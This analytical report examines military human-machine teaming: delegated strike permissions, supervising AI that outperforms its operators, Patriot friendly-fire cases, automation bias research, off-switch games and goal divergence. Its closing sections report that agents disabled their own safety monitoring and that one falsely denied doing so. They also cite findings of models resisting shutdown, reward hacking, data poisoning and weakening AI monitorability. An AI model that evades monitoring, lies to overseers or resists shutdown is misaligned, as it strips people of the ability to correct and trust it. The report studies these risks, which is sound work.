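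This limits the first premise to certain kinds of combat but does not refute it. The second is true of almost any single decision, though a fast machine can still choose the wrong target. The third is less certain, because an enemy who ignores the law may not have handed decisions to machines. Even if rivals do remove people, Britain has to consider what they gain. Doing so in missile defence gains seconds that could save a ship, but when choosing which buildings to bomb, it may mostly lead to more mistakes. In that case, Britain would do better to protect its forces with decoys and more air defences than to copy its rivals.

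### Deciding before the fighting starts

People can also keep up with machines by making their decisions earlier. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, ministers and senior officers could not oversee each sensitive operation as they did in recent counter-terrorism campaigns. Tollast and colleagues argue that they will have to delegate more to junior commanders, or at least be "more precise in the parameters they set out". When they delegate to machines, they will likewise need to set precise parameters in advance.

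In one scenario, a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, all in seconds and with nobody involved. The only human decisions would be those made beforehand. A commander might allow up to ten such strikes within two hours, against one type of launcher, in an area the residents have left.

This could save a lot of work. Suppose 20 such permissions would cover all 1,000 targets in the earlier example, and three people spend half an hour on each. That takes 30 hours of work, compared with 50 for reviewing the targets one by one, and most of it can happen before the fighting begins. The disadvantage is that each permission covers 50 targets on average, so an officer who writes a bad one could cause 50 bad strikes, rather than the single bad strike that results from misjudging one target. The limit of ten strikes would contain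 the damage, because somebody would have to look at the results before allowing more.

Limits set in advance suit defence against a fast missile because nothing harmless moves that fast. They are less suitable in a town, where the facts that make an attack lawful can change within minutes, so commanders there need to order fewer strikes or have more people review them.

### The person called in by exception

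Whether a person consulted only on exceptions is still a member of the team depends largely on who decides what counts as an exception. Suppose the software handles 1,000 targets an hour, makes 20 mistakes and refers the 50 targets with the lowest confidence scores to an officer. If 12 of the mistakes are among those 50, even a perfect officer can catch only 12. The other eight are among the 950 targets with higher confidence scores, which no person reviews.

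The unit could improve on this by also reviewing 50 of the confident decisions at random. This would find a hidden mistake every two or three hours on average, or about ten a day. That is too few to prevent most of the mistakes but enough to reveal a pattern, such as one model of lorry that keeps appearing. Reviewing 100 targets an hour for three minutes each takes five officers instead of 50.

Officers would meet Kaushal and colleagues' definition of a team if they chose which decisions the software must refer to them, checked a sample of the rest and tightened its limits when they found mistakes, even though they would never see most of the targets. An officer who only decides the cases the software refers takes part in 50 decisions an hour and has no influence on the other 950. For those 950, the officer is on standby rather than part of the team, and may have little recent experience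 to draw on when needed.

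## Supervising machines more competent than their operators

Keeping an officer in practice helps only if the officer's judgement can improve on the machine's. A competence gap exists when a machine performs a task better than the person supervising it. DCDC limited its 2018 note to narrow AI and expected people to keep understanding context better than machines, so it did not explain what a supervisor should do in that situation.

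### Speed, accuracy and reasoning

Some machines outperform their operators only in speed. The Phalanx gun fires before a sailor could decide, but the sailor might judge the target just as well given a recording and ten minutes. People can compensate for this difference in speed by deciding in advance what the gun may fire at.

Other machines are more accurate than their operators. Officers may identify vehicles in photographs less reliably than software does, however long they study them. The unit can at least measure this gap by testing both on vehicles whose identity it already knows.

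The hardest machines to supervise are those whose reasoning their operators cannot follow. A planning model might recommend moving a fuel depot because of a pattern in thousands of reports that no officer has time to read. The officer may be unable to tell whether the plan is good or bad. The outcome may not show this either, because nobody learns what would have happened if the depot had not been moved.

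A less competent person can still supervise well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In their 2024 UK government background paper for DCDC on teamed decision-makers, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle mention a driver who confirms a navigation instruction by looking out at a street name. The driver might not have planned a better route but can see whether this is the right street, and few military judgements can be checked so easily.

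### When overruling a better machine helps

Suppose an officer and a program each judge whether vehicles are military or civilian. The officer is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the program is no more likely to be wrong about the vehicles the officer gets wrong than about the others. The table gives the results for 1,000 vehicles if the program is right 90% or 98% of the time.

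| | Program right 90% of the time | Program right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 720 | 784 |
| Only the program is right | 180 | 196 |
| Only the officer is right | 80 | 16 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 4 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the officer and the program disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. With the 90% program, that happens for 260 vehicles. If the officer always defers to the program, the team gets 900 vehicles right. If the officer settles each disagreement, the team gets the 720 vehicles that both classify correctly, plus however many of the 260 the officer settles correctly. To beat 900, the officer has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements correctly, or about 69%. With the 98% program, the officer has to settle more than 196 of 212 correctly, or about 92%, to beat the program alone.

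In general, if the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *m*, the person has to settle more than this share of disagreements correctly:

*m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)]

When the two are equally good, the share is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the machine approaches perfection.

An officer who always sticks to their first answer is right in only 80 of the 260 disagreements, or 31%. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin would do better, but the team would still identify only 850 vehicles correctly. To beat the program, the officer has to recognise which of their own judgements are mistaken, which is a different skill from identifying vehicles.

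Commanders can apply a simpler version of the same condition. Overruling the program improves accuracy only if the program is wrong in more than half of the cases where the officer overrules it. This is harder when the officer and the program share weaknesses. If camouflage fools both, so that both are wrong about the same 60 vehicles instead of 20, the officer has to settle 78% of disagreements correctly, up from 69%.

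These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in war. Suppose that half the vehicles are military, that both kinds of mistake are equally common, and that striking a civilian vehicle is ten times as bad as letting a military one go. Vetoing a strike is then worthwhile if there is more than a one in 11 chance (about 9%) that the program is wrong. An officer should therefore veto every strike they disagree with when using the 90% program, which is wrong in 31% of disagreements, but not when using the 98% program, which is wrong in under 8%. This means a person can be a poor judge of identifications overall and still be a useful check on strikes. As programs improve, that benefit eventually disappears too, unless the person vetoes selectively.

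### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* says the battery had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence and that the accident had no single cause. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had failed. According to FlightGlobal, the battery's operators were newly trained, and vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf.

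John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had been warning about this kind of accident since 1992. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and it is easier to misidentify. The Army nevertheless came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, while reducing its crews' training and experience.

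After the Tornado was lost, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks nobody can expect people to stay alert like this or to take over well at the last minute.

Commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby so that people could check a target again before firing, but a battery still shot down a US Navy F-18. Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one fired immediately. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18. The safeguard had depended on someone remembering, in a hurry, how the launcher status and the automatic mode interacted.

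Patriot was faster than its crews but no better at identifying what was in the sky. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among its 11 engagements in the war. The shootdowns are therefore strong evidence about speed, vigilance and misplaced trust, but weaker evidence about supervising a machine that is more accurate than its operators.

In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence cites Hawley's article as evidence that well-integrated people are critical to guarding against catastrophic error. But Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases, and crews who expect the system to be wrong sometimes. The ministry's claim could still hold for such crews, but they would be expensive.

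### Whether officers trust machines too much

Automation bias is trusting automated advice too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is good. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the US warship Vincennes showed algorithm aversion in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

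Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 young people with a university education from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

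In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested, which is roughly what calibrated trust should look like.

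Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may count cadets as rejecting good advice when they were right at first and kept their answer. The 516 cadet trials behind it are about as many as one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

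The AI in the experiment was also no more competent than the people it advised. Its advice was designed to be wrong about half the time, while the cadets had scored 77% during practice. The public had scored 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' good results may therefore not carry over to a highly accurate AI.

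*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

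The result counts against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the study compared trust in an AI with trust in people, and officers could trust both too much. The participants also were not working through a real queue of targets in a war. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise reports that participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force did not always give weight to an AI's data. Ministers should therefore not assume that officers will be too trusting or too sceptical. They need to test the officers who will use a particular system, at the pace they will use it.

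### What happens when people and AI decide together

The broadest evidence on the competence gap comes from outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary). Adding AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

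Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel review results are consistent with this. If human and AI errors were independent, people needed to pick the right side in about 69% of disagreements to beat the AI, but the joint human-AI score, also 69%, implies that they did so in only about 60%.

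Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for proposals to use them to calibrate trust, although an average over many tasks can hide cases where they help. Human-machine combinations also did worse when people chose from fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or a picture. Approving a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to creating something.

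These experiments do not settle the military question. Many used students or online workers, the AI they tested is now several years old, and Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. That may be a poor way to combine the two, but most military systems with a "human in the loop" work this way.

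Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people. This gives some support to the ministry's "human by exception" approach, but fact-checkers do not face an enemy trying to make the AI confidently wrong.

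The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. This method pools opinions instead of letting one person overrule the machine. If their errors were independent, a majority vote between two officers who are each right 80% of the time and a program that is right 90% of the time would be right 92.8% of the time. With a program that is right 98% of the time, the vote would be right only 95.4% of the time, so it would be better to use the program's answer alone.

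### AI in dogfights

Air combat is the clearest military example of a machine outperforming people, at least in a simulator. The 2018 note mentioned an AI that beat instructors in simulated fights. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which no pilot has in a real fight.

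Real flights followed in September 2023, when AI software flew a modified F-16 in close manoeuvres against an F-16 flown by a human. In 2025 Saab and Helsing tested AI in a Gripen fighter, practising long-range combat against another Gripen. Both AI-controlled aircraft carried pilots who could take over. The US Air Force did not publish who won its dogfights, so the flights show that the software can handle a real aircraft, but not that it would beat a good pilot in a war.

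Safety pilots had a manageable job because they only had to recognise danger, such as two aircraft getting too close, and take the controls. They did not need to fight better than the software, and nobody on board could have improved its tactics by approving each turn.

### The illusion of a human decision

The "illusion of a human made decision" in paragraph 4.19 of the 2018 note came from AI filtering out the alternatives. A competence gap can create the same illusion without any filtering. An officer who is right 80% of the time and knows that the program is right 98% of the time should accept nearly all its identifications, even if the officer can see every photograph. If commanders told officers to disagree more often to prove their independence, there would be more mistakes.

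Trainers could test how much an officer is really deciding by slipping wrong recommendations, some subtle and some absurd, into an exercise. An officer who catches only the absurd ones is still a useful safeguard against gross errors, but one who approves even those is not providing a meaningful check.

Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a scale from human-only to machine-only. Seven factors, including time, risk, law and trust, determine where a decision falls. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines analyse data and make recommendations. Walker and Smeddle also acknowledge human weaknesses, including more than 100 known cognitive biases and, in the armed forces, deference to rank.

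Walker and Smeddle are less clear about what happens when the machine is more competent than its operator. They write that the human overseer needs to understand how a machine reached its decision, but also that even access to the source code may not be enough to predict what it will do. They expect trust to grow as machines prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy". If all of this is true, the armed forces will give more and more autonomy to machines whose decisions nobody can follow, and will do so because the machines performed well in conditions that an enemy will try to change.

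### Keeping people for accountability

One reply, in line with the 2022 policy, is that people are there to be accountable and so do not need to be more accurate than the machine. But people can die if an accountable officer keeps overruling a better program, so somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes are acceptable. An officer who instead accepts every recommendation becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the program's mistakes. The officer therefore needs the time and authority to refuse recommendations, and protection from blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught.

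The US Army did not provide that protection after the F-18 was lost. Its board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He also found that people in the system thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the American requirement for "positive human control".

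### Setting aims and limits

People could also decide what the machine is for and what it must never do, instead of checking its individual answers. An officer who identifies vehicles less accurately than the program can still forbid attacks within a mile of a hospital. Setting such limits suits a large competence gap better than approving each target, because it relies on knowledge and authority the officer has.

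Supervising a machine more competent than its operator requires limits that the machine cannot misread, a way to enforce them that does not depend on the machine's own software, and someone who notices when circumstances have changed. The standby setting on Patriot's launchers was a limit, but an officer's ambiguous order immediately removed it. A safer design would have required a separate, deliberate command to fire.

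Designers have to plan for such limits early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history partly supports this. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Short warning times made this restriction impractical against ballistic missiles, and it effectively took Patriot out of the war.

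Limits also work only if the machine will let people correct it, which depends on what it is in effect pursuing.

### Using machines to check machines

A second program can help the officer choose which cases to review. If two programs are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, then out of 1,000 vehicles they agree on the right answer for 810, agree on a wrong one for 10, and disagree about 180. If the officer reviews only those 180 and gets 80% of them right, the team is right about 954 vehicles, more than either program or the officer could get right alone.

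Most of the gain disappears if the programs share weaknesses. If they share half their errors, the team is right about only 930 vehicles. If they share all their errors, they never disagree, the score stays at 900, and their agreement falsely reassures the officer. The ministry would therefore need checkers built by different teams from different data, and would have to test them together on cases with known answers.

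A checker also has to be able to see what the other machine is doing. Operators now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that this is getting harder. It found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a frontier model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The tests covered general-purpose models, not military systems, but a headquarters that uses such a model for planning would have the same difficulty. Its officers would need checks that do not rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, such as comparing its fuel estimates with what the convoys used.

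## Whether a machine teammate shares its operators' goals

Officers could worry less about weak monitoring if they knew that the machine was working towards their goals. Goal divergence means that a machine in effect pursues something other than what its operators want. A machine with divergent goals can be fast, accurate and easy to use and still be a bad teammate.

### What acting together requires

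*Shared Agency*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher John Searle's example of picnickers in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the same park could make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers would be acting together. Searle argued that the difference lies in people's intentions. If he is right, watching a machine work smoothly beside a soldier is not enough to establish that the two are acting together.

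Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, has spent three decades working out what those intentions are. Bratman's 1992 account of "shared cooperative activity" has three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives a more detailed version, using two people who travel to Boston together:

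- Each intends that the two of them make the trip.
- Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
- Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and adjusts to what the other does.
- Other things being equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does.
- Both can know all of this about each other.

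A team needs a shared aim for its task, but its members don't have to agree on every reason for pursuing it. People travelling together can have different reasons for going, and politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

The armed aircraft that flies ahead of a Typhoon meets some of these conditions. It has a plan, fills in the details as it flies and rejects options that conflict with the plan, which is much of what Bratman means by planning. It also adjusts to the pilot's orders. But if the enemy jams the link before the pilot can cancel an attack, the aircraft may carry on without the pilot's support and so fail the fourth condition.

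It is harder to tell whether the aircraft intends anything about the pilot, but engineers can build a useful aircraft without knowing. Bratman presents the conditions as sufficient for acting together and accepts that there may be other ways to do it, so a machine that fails one of them might still count as acting together with the pilot.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, are stricter. They give four conditions that every participant must meet, and the aircraft does unevenly on them:

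- **An agreement to work together.** Klein and colleagues call this the "Basic Compact". It is often unspoken, and commits people to put shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones and to give a signal if they drop out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, might turn on the hazard lights. The aircraft can report a fault, but it accepts every permitted order, so its acceptance tells the pilot much less than a human wingman's would.
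- **Mutual predictability.** The pilot can predict that the aircraft will search the area it was given. How its software will react to something new is harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable can make this worse.
- **Mutual directability.** The pilot can redirect the aircraft until the enemy jams the link. The aircraft can influence the pilot only through its reports and requests.
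- **Common ground.** Both need the same relevant knowledge and assumptions. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff member to check that he had noticed a change on their shared display. A pilot who sees a target enter a village cannot make that call over a jammed link.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no machine that existed or was expected soon could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They expected that some might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions too literally and missing nuances. General-purpose models have exceeded part of that forecast. A model in 2026 can ask what an order is for, suggest a different goal and explain why it is stuck. But discussing goals with a model does not establish that its stated goal governs its behaviour.

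### Teammate or tool

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to calling machines collaborators. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that collaborators have, or act as if they have, similar status, such as comparable moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it does a job, but a person always chooses its purpose.

A machine teammate may serve the goals of someone other than its user. Evans and colleagues point out that employers will probably own most people's AI "co-workers", and the armed forces have a similar arrangement. When a sailor uses a program that ranks threats, a contractor and a procurement team chose the program's priorities, and their interests may differ from the sailor's.

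The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects, on more practical grounds, that designers who model machines on human colleagues may neglect what computers do differently from people, such as searching huge databases. He would prefer them to build powerful tools that people control.

Engineers can reply that "teammate" describes only how a machine functions. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call for observability and directability, which coactive design also requires, and a machine can have both without having a mind. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, also write of machines that function "less like tools and more like teammates".

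This answers the point about status well, since a sheepdog can work in a team without bearing moral responsibility. Goals are harder to keep out of the definition. *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the American research organisation MITRE, makes common ground a design requirement and describes it as shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions. A designer can display the machine's next move and current target, but the display may not reveal what the machine has learned to pursue in training.

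Evans and colleagues' alternative has the same problem. People choose an autopilot's goals, but a machine that learns can come to pursue goals that nobody chose.

### Three sources of goal divergence

Suppose the Army wants a drone to escort supply convoys and protect the officer commanding each one. The drone could end up doing something else for any of three reasons:

| Source | What happens | What might reveal it |
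|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | Engineers reward the drone for every hour without an attack, so it learns to recommend delays, because the enemy rarely attacks a convoy that stays at its base | Comparing high-scoring missions with what the commander wanted |
| Enemy tampering | The enemy slips altered pictures into the training data, so the drone ignores vehicles with a certain painted mark | Checking where the data came from, and looking for odd patterns in the drone's mistakes |
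| Wrong goal learned in training | The commander rode in the first lorry in every training run, so the drone learned to protect the first lorry | Putting the commander in a different lorry |

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) lists two well-known problems caused by badly specified objectives, reward hacking and negative side effects. In reward hacking, software scores well without doing the job, as the drone does when it keeps the convoy at home. A negative side effect is damage that the scoring formula does not count.

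It is harder to discover that a drone has learned to guard the first lorry instead of the commander's. The engineers rewarded the right thing, nobody tampered with the data, and the drone may guard the first lorry very well. Another hundred exercises with the commander in front would improve its record and its operators' trust in it without exposing the fault. In research on trust between people, this would be a question of benevolence, which a record of good performance cannot establish.

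In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence covered enemy tampering in the most detail. It warned that an enemy could poison data in ways no person would notice, and described stickers that made self-driving cars misread road signs. It also suggested subverting an enemy's robots before a war, for instance by infecting their components before manufacture.

In paragraph 3.13 of the note, DCDC comes closer to goal divergence. It calls for human oversight of machines in fast combat, partly to catch "emergent effects" that depart from the goals of their human managers. But these effects arise from interactions between machines. DCDC's example, in an earlier chapter, is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when by its account a small trader's algorithm set off the banks' automated trading systems, which temporarily wiped trillions of dollars off the US stock market in under 36 minutes. Such a crash could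 happen even if every program did what its owner wanted. The escort drone's fault is inside one machine, so an overseer watching how machines affect one another could easily miss it.

DCDC mentioned in a footnote that AI can learn society's biases from its training data, but the note's four chapters do not discuss a machine that learns the wrong goal. DCDC also treated clear measures of success as a sign that a task suits a machine, without considering that a clear measure might be the wrong one.

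### A team with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a mathematical model of a team that does share a goal. The model is a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The robot starts without knowing what the person wants and has to learn it from them.

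Sharing a reward is different from imitating a person. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself.

Earlier methods assumed that the person would do the job as well as possible while the robot watched. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can do better if the person also teaches. An instructor might fly an exaggerated detour around a village, using extra fuel to make it obvious that the machine should stay away.

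These games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the first method to work at scale was AssistanceZero, which helped players in the building game Minecraft when there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals they might have. The Minecraft setting did not include an enemy trying to forge the players' instructions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a simpler game to study when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot can take a planned action and prevent the person from switching it off, propose the action and wait for the person's response, or switch itself off.

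Suppose a supply drone can make one more trip before dark, and its software prioritises carrying ammunition over blood. The trip is worth +10 to the unit if it needs the ammunition more, and −20 if it needs the blood more. An officer can cancel the trip, which is worth 0, but misjudges the unit's needs 30% of the time.

| Chance that the unit needs ammunition more | Fly without asking | Propose the trip and wait | Switch off |
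|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | 5.7 | 0 |

At 60%, ammunition is the right load on 60 trips out of 100. The officer approves 42 of those, gaining 420, and also approves 12 of the 40 bad trips, losing 240. Waiting for the officer therefore gains 180, or 1.8 per trip. If the drone always flies without asking, it gains 600 and loses 800, a net loss of 200, or 2 per trip.

At 90%, the unit does better if the drone flies without asking, because the harm from the officer's mistakes outweighs the benefit of asking. Flying without asking becomes the better choice above about 82%. If the officer misjudged only 10% of trips, that threshold would be about 95%. If the officer never made a mistake, the drone would never gain by flying without asking.

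A drone has a reason to leave its off switch alone because an officer's decision about whether to use it is evidence about what the unit needs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the robot's uncertainty must be finely balanced. A robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to a person it knows is unreliable, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

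A competence gap weakens the drone's reason to defer to the officer, even when the drone shares the unit's goal perfectly. The model accounts for the unit's interests but not the officer's authority, so if the law or the chain of command requires the officer to decide, engineers have to build in that requirement separately.

The drone also needs accurate beliefs. If it puts the chance at 90% when the true figure is 60%, it will fly without asking, and the unit will get −2 per trip instead of 1.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the researcher Carey with the general point that a machine with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality may resist correction even inside this framework. A machine with another source of information may also do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 result that private information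 can lead even an aligned machine to resist shutdown. This could apply to a drone that has seen something the officer has not.

### When the reward is not shared

Now suppose the contractor trained the drone to complete deliveries. The drone scores 10 points for every completed trip, whatever the unit needed, and nothing for a cancelled one. When there is a 60% chance that ammunition is the right load, the officer approves 54 trips out of 100. The drone averages 5.4 points per planned trip if it asks the officer first and 10 if it doesn't.

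The officer's veto still contains information about the unit's needs, but those needs don't affect the drone's score, so the veto is now only an obstacle. Making the drone less certain about the unit's needs would therefore not help, and neither would a better officer. The drone flies every time, and the unit gets −2 per trip.

One remedy is to reward the machine for accepting correction as well as for doing its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of such rewards can guarantee that the machine accepts correction in an adapted version of the off-switch game. The paper counts the switch as working only if the machine ends up off after it has waited and the person has said no. The guarantee applies to a machine that pursues those rewards, so engineers would still have to make sure that training did not teach it to pursue something similar instead,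 as happened with the first lorry.

Unconditional obedience would be dangerous in war, because an enemy could forge an order to shut down a ship's missile defences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem in terms of particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request can vary. For a weapon, someone would have to list those circumstances and give the weapon a reliable way to recognise them.

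### Medics and an AI with the same priorities

Dstl has been testing a simpler idea, that people may delegate more readily to a machine that makes decisions as they do. In October 2025 it ran trials with DARPA at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the trials concerned triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. They used cases with no "correct" answer and looked at four attributes:

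- merit: for instance, whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first
- the quality of life a patient could expect
- how long a patient could expect to live
- affiliation: whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable

The researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios, then in virtual reality. They next used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

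The methods came from DARPA's In the Moment programme. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes a system built for the programme, in which a language model scores each option against a person's attributes. The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) similarly labels several answers to each scenario as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion, and the model has to choose the answer that matches its target.

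Dstl's account contains no results, but the American programme has some. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 US military medical staff tended to trust an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an AI aligned to them and a baseline version, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible, because participants may choose the aligned AI even if they prefer it only slightly.

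In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines trust as willingness to delegate difficult decisions. The trials can therefore measure whether medics would hand over a decision, but not whether they should. Concealing the AI helped Dstl separate the effect of shared priorities from attitudes to machines, but it also means the trials cannot establish whether medics would delegate to something they knew was an AI.

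An AI can resemble a person without sharing that person's purpose. Two medics who both want to save as many lives as possible can differ on all four attributes. An AI can also match a medic's answers in every test scenario without having learned why the medic gave them. If blood runs out halfway through an emergency, the medic can work out how to save lives now, but a profile built from other choices may give the AI little guidance. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) adds that when a person and a robot do separate tasks, even matching their reward functions does not guarantee that their values align.

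Making an AI resemble its operators can work against its purpose. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first. A medic with strong loyalty to their unit might like an AI that shared it, but that AI could put a comrade ahead of a more badly wounded enemy. Dstl asked about affiliation only where injuries were comparable, and a working system would have to limit any preference for comrades to those cases.

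Similar priorities could still help with predictability, one of Klein and colleagues' four conditions, because a medic can more easily guess what a like-minded colleague will do.

### General-purpose agents in 2026

Some of the most direct evidence of machines acting against their operators' wishes comes from general-purpose agents. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) covers two recent cases that OpenAI had described. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

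Whatever the cause, the agent that denied it broke the Basic Compact, because it stopped cooperating with its overseers and misled them about it. It need not have had a hostile goal. Monitoring that slows a task is an obstacle to an agent trained to finish tasks, just as the officer's veto is to a drone trained to complete deliveries. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing whether agents accept shutdown, cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that found incomplete tasks can cause some leading models to resist shutdown. But without an explanation from OpenAI, nobody can say whether its agents had a badly specified objective, had learned the wrong goal or had misread their instructions.

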